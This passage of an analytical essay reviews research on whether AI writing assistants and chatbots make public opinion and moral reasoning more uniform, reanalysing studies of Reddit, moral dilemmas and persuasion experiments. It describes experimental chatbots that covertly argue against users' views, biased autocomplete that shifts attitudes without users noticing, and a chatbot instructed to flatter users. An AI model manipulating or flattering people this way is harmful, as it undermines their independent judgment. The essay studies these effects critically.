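| Replies move halfway to posts at −1 and 1 | −2, −1, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the second row, each thread has become more uniform, but the two threads have moved apart and the variance across the forum has more than doubled. This happens because the posts are more extreme than the typical reply. In the third row, the posts are only as partisan as the average reply, so the same echoing makes the whole forum more alike. A study that measures similarity only within threads cannot distinguish the two cases.

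The mechanism is sound, but the evidence that it operated on r/politics is weak. We can reconstruct how the authors' scores changed over time from the published regression coefficients. The table gives each group's score relative to its level in autumn 2021, and a plus sign means the group was more conservative than it was then.

| Period | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
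| December 2021 to February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September to November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022 to February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

After ChatGPT's release, conservative authors moved 0.0003 in the liberal direction, and liberal authors moved 0.0001. Almost all of the effect comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups departed from the earlier year's pattern but did not diverge in absolute terms. Their conclusion therefore holds only if the two groups normally move towards the centre every winter.

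Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation for the earlier movement. The months in which the researchers labelled the authors include September to November 2021, the first period in the table. Someone who wrote a few comments that autumn, one of which happened to mention gun violence, could be labelled "liberal" for that reason alone. Their average would then drift back towards its usual level over the following months. This would make both groups appear to become more moderate in the winter of 2021 but not a year later, when the labels were already old.

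Regression to the mean should be strongest among authors with few comments, whose averages are the least reliable, and among those with the most extreme scores. The results show this pattern. The estimated effect on liberal authors is 0.0082 for less active authors and 0.0022 for active ones. By extremity, it is 0.0146 for the most extreme third and 0.0007 for the most centrist third.

Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect among less active authors to heavier use of ChatGPT, because these authors' comments became longer and more machine-like relative to the year before. But this relative change also comes from the comparison year. The average length of less active authors' comments changed by less than a quarter of a word from the months before ChatGPT's release to the months after, and the detector rated the later comments slightly more human. Rerunning the analysis with authors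 labelled by their comments from before September 2021 would show how much of the effect remains.

The finding about echoing relies on treating 30% of the comments as AI-assisted, namely those that a detector from 2019 rated least human. That is almost certainly far more than the true share in the first three months of ChatGPT. These comments were also longer, so they had more room for partisan phrases. And a score based on phrases cannot distinguish agreement from disagreement, because someone who attacks "voter ID laws" uses the same phrase as someone who defends them.

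People also echo one another without AI. Liu and Shu studied 192,975 replies on r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal and found that replies resembled the comment they answered more closely than other comments from the same thread did, especially when the two people were on opposite sides. This resemblance did not increase after ChatGPT's release and, if anything, decreased slightly among replies that did not quote the other person.

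Those two forums also did not become clearly more divided. Liu found no reliable difference in how the similarity of comments within each camp changed after 2022. The distance between the camps had been shrinking before ChatGPT's release, but afterward it stayed flat in r/AskConservatives and rose slightly in r/AskALiberal. These results do not support the idea that ChatGPT widened political divisions on Reddit, but they do not refute Wang and colleagues either. Embeddings may miss a change in partisan phrases, and people who join a forum to question the other side may behave differently from the users of r/politics.

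The evidence that hostility fell on r/politics is more solid, since the fall came in the winter of ChatGPT's release and hostility barely changed the year before. The fall was small, at about 3% of a standard deviation, and the fall in toxicity, a related measure, was smaller still. Wang and colleagues also found the fall in hostility in comments that looked human-written, and suggest that polite AI text had improved the tone of the whole forum. However, the US midterm elections were on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and political arguments may instead have cooled down because the campaign was over.

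## Moral language and moral reasons

Moral expression consists of the moral words, verdicts and reasons in what a person says or writes. Any one of these can become more uniform while the other two stay varied, so researchers have to measure them separately.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses a dilemma from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. One poster's brother got into graduate school and asked for help with the fees. The poster can afford to pay but has two children, and wonders whether it is acceptable to refuse. In the paper's illustration, three answers are that refusing is wrong. The reasons given are that family comes first, that helping would set the children a good example, and that paying would be right if it didn't put the children at risk. A fourth answer is that refusing is acceptable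 because parents have a greater obligation to their own children.

The first three answers reach the same verdict for different reasons. If all three writers came to give the same reason, that family comes first, the verdicts would still split three to one, and only a count of reasons would show that their answers had become more alike. A count of moral words might not show the disagreement at all, because the first and fourth answers both appeal to family duty but reach opposite verdicts.

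### How researchers measure words, verdicts and reasons

Vocabulary is the easiest part of moral expression to measure. Many researchers use word lists based on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A program counts how often a text uses words from each list. But people seldom use explicitly moral words in everyday conversation. *MFTCXplain* (2025) also cites research in which the link between these words and people's own moral concerns varied by foundation. Text length can distort the counts as well. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) checked for this by rescoring models' answers with a classifier that judges the text as a whole, and found the same patterns as the word count.

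Word lists also match human judgment poorly. Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, ran four automatic methods on 80,700 texts in which human annotators had found at least one of the five foundations. A weighted word list exactly matched the annotators' labels for 1.5% of the texts, and a word list combined with embeddings did so for 5.9%. Two trained classifiers each matched about 13%, although one was trained on some of the same data. An exact match on all five foundations is a strict test, but even the classifiers make many mistakes.

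Verdicts are simple to count, but researchers often reduce them to the majority view. Suppose 55 of 100 people call the refusal wrong, 45 call it acceptable, and a model calls it wrong every time. The model matches the majority view, but comparing the shares of "acceptable" verdicts shows the difference between 45% for the people and 0% for the model.

To measure reasons, a program or human annotators label each free-text explanation with the values it appeals to, such as loyalty or autonomy. The number of distinct values found depends on the choice of labels, because care, compassion and well-being could count as three values or one. Also, the reason a person or model gives may not be what produced the verdict.

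### A narrower range of reasons

Russo and colleagues compared people's and models' verdicts and reasons on the same dilemmas. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one without the forum's typical wording, so that models would be less likely to recognise it or side with the narrator. They kept only the 1,618 retellings (7.2%) that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum. These dilemmas had 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each. For each human judgment, they asked every model for one verdict and a reason.

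For the verdicts, they calculated the difference between the model's share of "acceptable" answers and the share among people. The average difference was 25 percentage points for the OpenAI models and 28 for Anthropic's Claude models. Mixing answers from all ten models reduced it to 22. Agreement was good when at least 90% of people gave the same verdict and worst when people were almost evenly split, with a difference of about 34 points for the OpenAI models.

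Much of this pattern would appear even if a model always sided with the majority. Such a model would give the majority verdict 100% of the time, which is 5 points above the human share when 95% of people agree and 45 points above it when 55% do. So the finding is mainly that models repeat one verdict where people disagree, not that they choose the less popular one.

To compare reasons, the researchers used a program that names the values in a text. It produced 3,783 expressions, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". Grouping them automatically gave poorly separated clusters, so five people revised the groups by hand, and four of them arrived at the same list of 60 values. The table shows the ten most common values, each as a share of all mentions.

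| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Tenth value | 3.2% (responsibility) | 2.1% (freedom) |
| All ten | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten values are the same for the models and for people, so the models concentrated on values that people also mention most. Autonomy, care and well-being alone account for about three quarters of the gap between 81.6% and 35.2%.

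The top-ten share ignores how evenly mentions divide among the values. *Normalised entropy* takes this into account:

H = (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to value i, and K is the number of values on the list. The top line is the same sum that gives the effective number of stances. Dividing by log K, its highest possible value, puts the result between 0 (every mention is of one value) and 1 (all values are equally common).

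Suppose the list has only four values: family, care, fairness and autonomy. Ten people comment on the brother's fees. Four mention family, three mention care, two mention fairness and one mentions autonomy. The sum is 1.28 and log 4 is 1.39, so H is 1.28/1.39, or 0.92. Of ten answers from a model, seven mention care and three mention autonomy. The sum is then 0.61, so H is 0.44.

In the real data, the average normalised entropy within a dilemma was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was wider for dilemmas on which people disagreed. If Russo and colleagues divided by the logarithm of 60, these figures are equivalent to about 10 equally common values for people and between six and seven for models. Across all dilemmas, the shares in the table imply at least 39 for people and at most 18 for models. The gap is smaller within a single dilemma, probably because people appeal to different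 values in different situations, while models use much the same ones in each. It could also be smaller partly because 32 comments are too few to include many rare values.

In Russo and colleagues' list of values that people mention more often than models do, the largest excess is 41%, for inclusivity. This is hard to reconcile with the top-ten shares, which imply that the average value outside the top ten has a share of people's mentions three and a half times as large as its share of models' mentions. Both could be true if the 41% compares raw counts and the models' answers contained many more mentions in total. In that case, the models would have added mentions of common values more than they dropped mentions of rare ones.

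The comparison is imperfect because people read the original posts while the models read more abstract retellings, which may leave out details that prompt particular reasons. In a separate check, readers of the two versions understood the main facts in the same way. AI may also have written some of the 2024 comments counted as human, which would probably make the measured gap too small. The forum's users write in English and choose to judge strangers in public, so their range of reasons may differ from other people's.

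A model's narrow range can also be widened. When Russo and colleagues told the models which values people tend to mention on each topic, the top-ten share fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and the average difference in verdicts fell from 22 points to 8. On 300 new dilemmas, the difference in verdicts fell from 24 points to 11. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found separate patterns for the five moral foundations in the internal activity of 14 open models. A model can therefore represent more moral distinctions than its usual answers express.

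### Tests on newer models

The models in the comparison are now old. In the preprint, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) list GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, three Claude models from the 3 and 3.5 generations, Llama 3, Qwen 1.5, DBRX and a Mistral model. No one seems to have repeated the 60-value comparison on current models, but two 2026 studies address similar questions.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short moral problems. Each model matched the majority verdict of human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases. To compare reasons, the researchers had people and models choose from ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. They then calculated the *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of principles two answers share divided by the number of distinct principles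 in both answers combined. If one answer cites harm and honesty and the other cites harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. On everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model.

In one problem, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth "because I stole this car". People and models all rejected the excuse. Most people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Models also appealed to respect more often than people did and to promise-keeping less often. This supports the idea that people and models can reach the same verdict for different reasons, but it doesn't confirm the large gap in variety, because the list had only ten principles and the human answers came from a pool of five annotators.

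*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that only people raised with those that only models raised across 500 dilemmas. The ones only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit, while the ones only models raised were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. This was true of every model tested.

### What rewriting does to moral cues

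When people use AI only to polish their writing, the text may keep their reasons but lose other signs of their values. Sourati and colleagues tested this with 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had filled in a questionnaire on the five moral foundations. They combined each person's posts and trained classifiers to predict whether that person had scored high or low on each foundation. They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite the texts, and ran the same classifiers on the rewritten versions.

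The average F1 score fell from 0.640 to 0.578. F1 reflects both how many of a classifier's positive predictions are correct and how many of the actual positives it finds. Random guessing would have scored 0.521, so rewriting removed about half of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. But the classifiers were trained only on unedited text, so the rewritten text might still contain information about the authors' values in a form the classifiers had not learned to recognise. Training new classifiers on rewritten text could test this.

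The errors were also systematic. The classifiers more often judged authors to have strong moral concerns after their texts were rewritten, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.61). In a separate set of speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, rewriting often led the classifiers to mistake Republicans for Democrats, a much larger effect (d = 1.35). These speeches come from a collection that goes back to the 1870s, so modernising the language of older ones might change a classifier's guess without changing the politics they express. Human readers also might not notice the shifts that the classifiers detected.

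In the third part of their work, Sourati and colleagues looked at links between people's values and the kinds of words they use. Of the 13 links they highlight for moral values, seven were no longer statistically significant after rewriting, including those between concern for fairness and religious words and between concern for purity and words about sanctity. The link between concern for purity and religious words remained, with a correlation of 0.206 before rewriting and 0.211 after.

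Losing statistical significance is a poor test of whether a link has disappeared. The correlation between loyalty and words about friends fell only from 0.075 to 0.060, but Sourati and colleagues count it as lost because its p-value was 0.08. With about 3,640 texts, a correlation of 0.060 would normally have a p-value of about 0.0003, so the reported figure may be a mistake. All these links were weak to begin with. Even at a correlation of 0.206, religious words account for only about 4% of the variation in people's purity scores.

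Greco and colleagues had 12 open models revise, rewrite or continue human texts, and found that the change in moral expression depended on the task and the instruction. They used only texts for which their classifier's labels exactly matched the human labels, so the results may not apply to texts whose moral content is harder to identify.

### Moral expression in public text

Models give a narrow range of moral reasons and can distort people's writing when they rewrite it, but this does not show that the public's moral expression has converged. For that to happen, people would also have to use AI when they write about right and wrong, and keep its reasons often enough to change the overall mix.

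The figures from Russo and colleagues give a rough estimate of how large the change could be. The ten values that models mention most make up 81.6% of models' mentions and about 34% of people's. If models supplied a fifth of the mentions in a forum and people supplied the rest as before, the ten values would make up 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 81.6%, or about 44%, assuming that people don't edit the models' reasons. A rise of about ten points should be easy to detect in a large forum, but nobody seems to have looked for it.

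No adequate study appears to have tracked the range of moral reasons in public text from before November 2022 to after it. The closest work measures something else or ends too early. *Rising Moralization in Social Media Discourse* analysed 9.7 million posts on Twitter (now X) and found that moral language rose sharply between 2013 and 2021, with a similar trend in 2.1 billion Reddit comments. The rise came partly from individual users using more moral language and partly from changes in who was posting. Any later study would have to account for this earlier trend. The paper's findings concern the amount of moral language, which can increase even while people give a wider range of reasons.

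Changes in what people write about could also mislead a later study. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes researchers who examined 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. A simple count of moral words before and after the launch would therefore reflect arguments about AI as well as any effect of writing with it.

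Much of the data for a better test already exists. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses an r/AmITheAsshole archive that ends in April 2020 and has more than seven million comments with verdicts. Russo and colleagues collected 2024 comments from the same forum. A researcher could label the reasons in both datasets with the same list of values, match the dilemmas by topic and the comments by length, and add comments from the years in between to check for a pre-trend.

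Experiments on persuasion do not show whether AI makes people's moral expression more alike. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted the moral judgments of 53 people towards stricter standards in some cases and more lenient ones in others. Such shifts need not make people's judgments more similar.

### Differences between models

People's moral expression might also stay varied if they use models with different moral emphases. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's poor year. The models rated each from 0 to 4 for how wrong it was, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans from an earlier study.

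Models from the same company tended to resemble one another and to differ from those of other companies. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. Only models from Meta and xAI rated breaches of social convention at least as severely as people did. When explaining their ratings, xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who take moral advice from different companies' models might therefore receive different reasons.

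But most of the models differed from the American average in the same direction. They judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. If this has continued, competition between companies would preserve some differences of emphasis, but the public as a whole would still be drawn towards care and fairness. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) also reports that earlier tests found both consistent biases and patterns specific to each model.

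Kirgis compared the models with the average American rather than with the spread among Americans, so the results don't show whether 21 models disagree as much as 21 people would. Machidon and colleagues compared three leading models with five human annotators more directly. On everyday wrongs, the average overlap in reasons was 0.69 between two models, even though they came from rival companies, and 0.42 between two people. The annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so a more mixed group would probably have differed more.

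## Whether changes in text show changes in values

Suppose letters to a ministry about planned bypasses appeal to residents' well-being far more often in 2026 than they did in 2021. Someone might conclude that AI has made the public care more about well-being. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The text changed.
2. AI caused the change.
3. The text says what its author meant.
4. What the author meant is the author's own attitude.
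5. That attitude reflects a lasting value.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. If any premise were false, the letters couldn't show whether people's values had changed or stayed the same.

### Objections to each premise

Text can appear to have changed because the letters are longer or come from different people, even if nobody writes differently. The claim that the text changed is well supported if the change remains in passages of equal length by the same writers and departs from the earlier trend.

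To show that *AI caused the change*, a researcher must rule out other events since 2022, such as a planning law that tells officials to consider well-being. AI can add appeals to well-being to the letters itself, or it can influence residents, who then write such appeals on their own. Only the second involves a change in anyone's mind. A high share of AI-modified letters therefore supports the premise that AI caused the change but weakens the premise that the letters express what their authors meant. Better evidence for the whole inference would be a change in letters that people wrote without AI, with the largest change among people whom researchers had randomly assigned more exposure to AI.

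The objection to the premise that a text expresses what its author meant is that people approve wording they would not have chosen. Writers in the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited. Tests on Facebook posts suggested that rewriting also weakens the links between people's words and their values. A researcher could check the premise by asking people to list their reasons before they see a draft, then comparing the list with the final letter.

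A change in the letters is weaker evidence that the public's values have shifted if AI drafting can cause the same change. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that values have shifted. Before AI, a real shift would have changed the letters 90% of the time, and other causes would have changed them 20% of the time without a shift. Seeing the change would then have raised the analyst's estimate from 10% to 33%. If AI drafting now produces the same change 80% of the time without a shift, seeing it raises the estimate only to 11%.

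People can mean what they write in a letter without revealing their own attitude. A resident may write about well-being because planners have to consider it, while privately worrying about the price of their house. People wrote strategically long before AI, but an assistant could make it easier by suggesting arguments that officials accept. A change in text is stronger evidence of a change in values if people give the same view when they answer anonymously and without AI.

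An attitude can also change without a change in any lasting value, as when new traffic figures turn someone against the road. Researchers can look for a change in values by checking whether the person judges unrelated issues by the same standard months later.

### What people think after writing with AI

Some experiments ask people for their views directly instead of inferring them from text. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. Afterwards the writers answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. Both the posts and the survey answers moved towards the assistant's side. The experiment showed that a writing assistant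 can change attitudes as well as text, but it covered only one topic, and the survey came straight after the writing.

Several of the same researchers then ran two experiments on 2,582 people to test whether the AI's arguments alone were responsible for the shift in attitudes (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. One group had no help, another received autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, and another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that attitudes in the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than in the group without help. The list had a weaker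 effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect of writing with autocomplete.

Attitudes also moved among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested words. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because these users selected themselves into the group. But they would, if anything, be more likely than others to disagree with the suggestions. A detector would probably label their essays human-written, so a low share of AI-modified text doesn't rule out that AI influenced what people think.

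In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, then gave each person one of four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, and the control group did not move. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. Most users thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced.

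The researchers offer three explanations. People may adjust their stated attitude to match what they have written, infer their attitude from that text, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. If recall is the reason, the effect should probably fade as people forget the arguments. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

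People's confidence can change in the opposite direction from the confidence their text expresses. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs, for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of being able to make them more confident. Yet AI assistance made the writers in the British experiment look more confident. Someone who discussed an issue with a chatbot and then had it draft a letter might therefore become less confident in their view, even as the letter made them sound more confident. Testing this would require measuring both kinds of confidence in the same people.

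### Chatbots with a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to measuring values. They studied how far people judge actions by rules, such as never killing an innocent person, and how far by outcomes. They had people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, set up to reason either from rules or from outcomes.

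Each dilemma describes a harmful act. In ten of them, the act would bring about a greater good, so rules and outcomes point to different answers. In the other ten, the benefit is too small, so both count against the act. Let c be the share of acts that a person rejects when rules and outcomes agree, and i the share when they conflict. The standard formulas are

U = c − i

D = i / (1 − U)

U measures how much a greater good changes a person's verdicts. D measures how often the person rejects harm when they haven't already decided based on outcomes. Someone who rejects nine acts out of ten when rules and outcomes agree, and six out of ten when they conflict, has U = 0.3 and D = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. With only one of these scores, a researcher couldn't tell whether a person had come to care more about rules or less about outcomes.

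In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a randomly assigned chatbot before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The table gives the difference between the two chatbot groups in standard deviations.

| Inclination | Before | Straight after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by rules | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
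| Judging by outcomes | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects, but in two weeks the difference in judging by rules shrank by about 40% and the difference in judging by outcomes shrank by about a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight. We don't know how much of either difference would remain after a year.

Random assignment makes it very likely that the chatbots caused the difference between the groups in this experiment. But the experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how much people would have changed just by answering the same questions again.

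A more serious problem is that people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who has talked through a vivid dilemma may well remember the verdict two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues consider that gap long enough to limit the effect of memory, and conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have shown whether people were applying a changed standard or repeating an earlier answer.

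The second experiment did include a no-AI group. Among 274 Americans, those who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on judging by rules than people who answered alone, and 0.75 lower on judging by outcomes. Those who talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.67 higher on judging by outcomes but did not clearly differ on rules.

Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies on seven-point scales. The chatbots had not discussed these policies, so the ratings tested whether a change in moral standards carries over to other issues. Lyu and colleagues report *indirect effects*, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on an inclination by the strength of the link between that inclination and support for a policy. The rule-based chatbot, through its effect on judging by rules, reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11.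 The largest effect was −0.52 points, on a policy of free choice in abortion. The list also included torturing terrorists and banning private gun ownership, so the change didn't favour the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who judge by rules are warier of actively endorsing a policy that might violate one. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable indirect effect on any policy.

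This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomised only the chatbots, so the link between judging by rules and opposing a policy is a correlation that something else, such as religion, could explain. The rule-based chatbot also made people judge less by outcomes, which could have pushed their policy views the other way. Comparing the three groups' average policy ratings would avoid both problems, but the main results give the indirect effects instead. People also rated the policies in the same session, so it is unknown whether any change in their views lasted.

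### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject people wrote or talked about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose the subjects themselves. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

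Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, the standard error on 0.034 would be about 0.04 before any adjustment for people's earlier answers, so the true covert effect could be zero or several times larger than estimated, but it would still be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

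The gap is probably due to exposure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science between receiving an argument and accepting it. A survey experiment in effect guarantees that people receive the argument, so it measures only acceptance. If an open conversation moves opinion by 21 points, but only one user in 20 would choose to have it, the average effect across all users is about one point.

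Covertness is a less likely explanation. The autocomplete users were mostly unaware of any influence, yet their attitudes still moved by nearly half a point when everyone had to write about the topic. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was.

For the same reason, experiments with models built to persuade provide little evidence about ordinary use. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people talked for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader about one of ten British policy questions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the AI moved views about five points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. This result shows what a model can do when it is instructed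 to persuade and the other person has agreed to listen, which is not the situation when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

A model can change minds without being told to persuade. When *Just the Facts* removed the AI's persuasive aim but let it present facts and counterarguments, belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the persuasive version. The effect weakened sharply only when the AI could not use evidence and reasoned argument. Bhat and colleagues similarly point out that even a writing assistant with no declared opinion has to choose which examples and framings to suggest. Ordinary assistants may therefore change attitudes on subjects people often ask about and have almost no effect on others.

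Tadepalli argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world, and that there is no evidence of it there. The lack of visible cases is weak evidence on its own, because nobody would notice a one-point change in a country's opinions without a comparison group. The field experiment supports the same view much more strongly, although it covers only one policy over eight weeks.

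### When persuasion makes people more alike

Whether a large effect on attitudes is convergence depends on where the models push people. In the table, the ratings of the five people from the first section, who rated a policy 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, each move by up to one point.

| What the models do | New scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Push everyone up | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 4 |
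| Push everyone towards 6 | 3, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5.4 | 1.84 |
| Push each person further towards their own side | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Push each person against their own side | 3, 5, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 1.6 |

Models that push everyone in the same direction shift opinions without bringing them closer together, unless some people reach the end of the scale. Opinions converge if the models draw people towards a common point, for example by all favouring the same moderate answer. A chatbot that opposes whatever its user thinks, like the covert one in the field experiment, also narrows the spread, but few companies would want to sell it. If opinions in a large group have a variance of 4 and rival models push each person up or down by one point at random, the variance rises to 5.

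Agreeable chatbots can push people apart. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to treat the user's actions in a personal conflict as reasonable and justified. If two people on opposite sides of a quarrel used this same chatbot, each would come away with support for their own side.

Real models probably do some of each. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that a biased model could sway a whole population if enough people used it. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and on 18 of 20 scales all three changed readers' impressions of writers in the same direction. Those impressions were more about qualities such as clarity, warmth and confidence than about which side a writer was on. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' own opinions 1.4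 points further on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones did, but towards whatever position the paragraph took, and writers use AI to argue for both sides.

The moral dilemmas provide a direct check, because Lyu and colleagues published the spread of scores as well as the averages. Across the two groups in the first experiment combined, the variance in judging by rules rose from 0.67 at the start to 1.06 at the follow-up, and the variance in judging by outcomes rose from 0.59 to 1.24. People had become less alike, as one would expect when two chatbots push them in different directions.

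But the gap between the groups accounts for only about a fifth of this increase. The rest arose among people who had talked to the same chatbot. Perhaps the chatbot convinced some of them and not others, which would widen the spread of their judgments. Repeated testing could also have played a part, but the second experiment, where everyone took the test once, had a similar result. The spread was about the same in the rule-based chatbot's group as among people without AI, and larger in the outcome-based chatbot's group. So a shared chatbot changed the average person's moral judgments without making its users more similar.

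### Hard cases

A tenant tells a chatbot that the bathroom has been damp for a year and asks for a letter to the landlord. The chatbot's letter mentions the landlord's duty of care, the health of the tenant's children and fairness to people who pay their rent on time. The tenant agrees with all of it and sends it.

The complaint is sincere, and a council that dismissed such letters because a detector had flagged them would be ignoring real grievances. The reasons given in the letter are weaker evidence of the tenant's values, because it is easier to agree with a reason than to think of one, and the tenant may never have thought about fairness before reading the draft. The tenant's approval doesn't reliably show that the tone is right either, since writers in the British experiment approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme than they wanted. Researchers can therefore use AI-drafted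 letters to estimate how many tenants have damp bathrooms, but if they count the moral reasons in the letters, they are partly measuring which reasons the chatbot tends to give.

People can adopt a word without changing their views. Podcast speakers took up "delve" without any known change in their opinions. Moral words are more likely to mislead researchers. Suppose a woman who used to say that people should be left alone now says that we should respect their autonomy. A count of moral words would show a change. To check whether her values have changed too, a researcher could ask her about cases where autonomy conflicts with something else she cares about, such as a friend's safety. If her verdicts are the same as before, only her vocabulary has changed.

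Speakers may also stop using "autonomy" because it has come to sound generic or inauthentic, as Han suggests can happen to AI-like forms. The decline would then reflect their opinion of chatbots rather than of autonomy.

A writer can come to believe a neutral draft that misreported his view when he sent it. For example, a man who opposes a bypass might ask a chatbot for a letter and get a balanced one, much like the neutral essays that were more common among heavy chatbot users. He might send it because he is busy. If he rereads it over the next month and repeats its points to a neighbour, he may become undecided himself.

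A survey at the end of the month would show that his letter matches his attitude, and an analyst might conclude that the letter had been accurate all along. Only a measurement of his attitude from before he saw the draft would show that the letter came before the attitude. The autocomplete experiments make this sequence plausible, but their suggestions were one-sided, and a balanced draft may be less memorable. If balanced drafts do have this effect, opinions would really converge, because supporters and opponents would both move towards the middle.

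**Varied texts despite converging values.** People who share a standard can still disagree about what to do. Lyu and colleagues expected this of their outcome-based chatbot. People who agree that only outcomes matter may still predict different outcomes, and so support different policies. If every resident came to judge the bypass by total well-being, half of them might write that it would save lives and half that it would ruin the village. Measures of stance, wording and argument would all show variety, even though the residents' values had converged.

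To uncover the common standard, researchers could fix the facts by asking residents to assume that the road will prevent two deaths a year and destroy three farms, and then asking whether they should support it. If the disagreement nearly disappears, it was about the road's effects, but if it remains, residents are weighing lives and farms differently.

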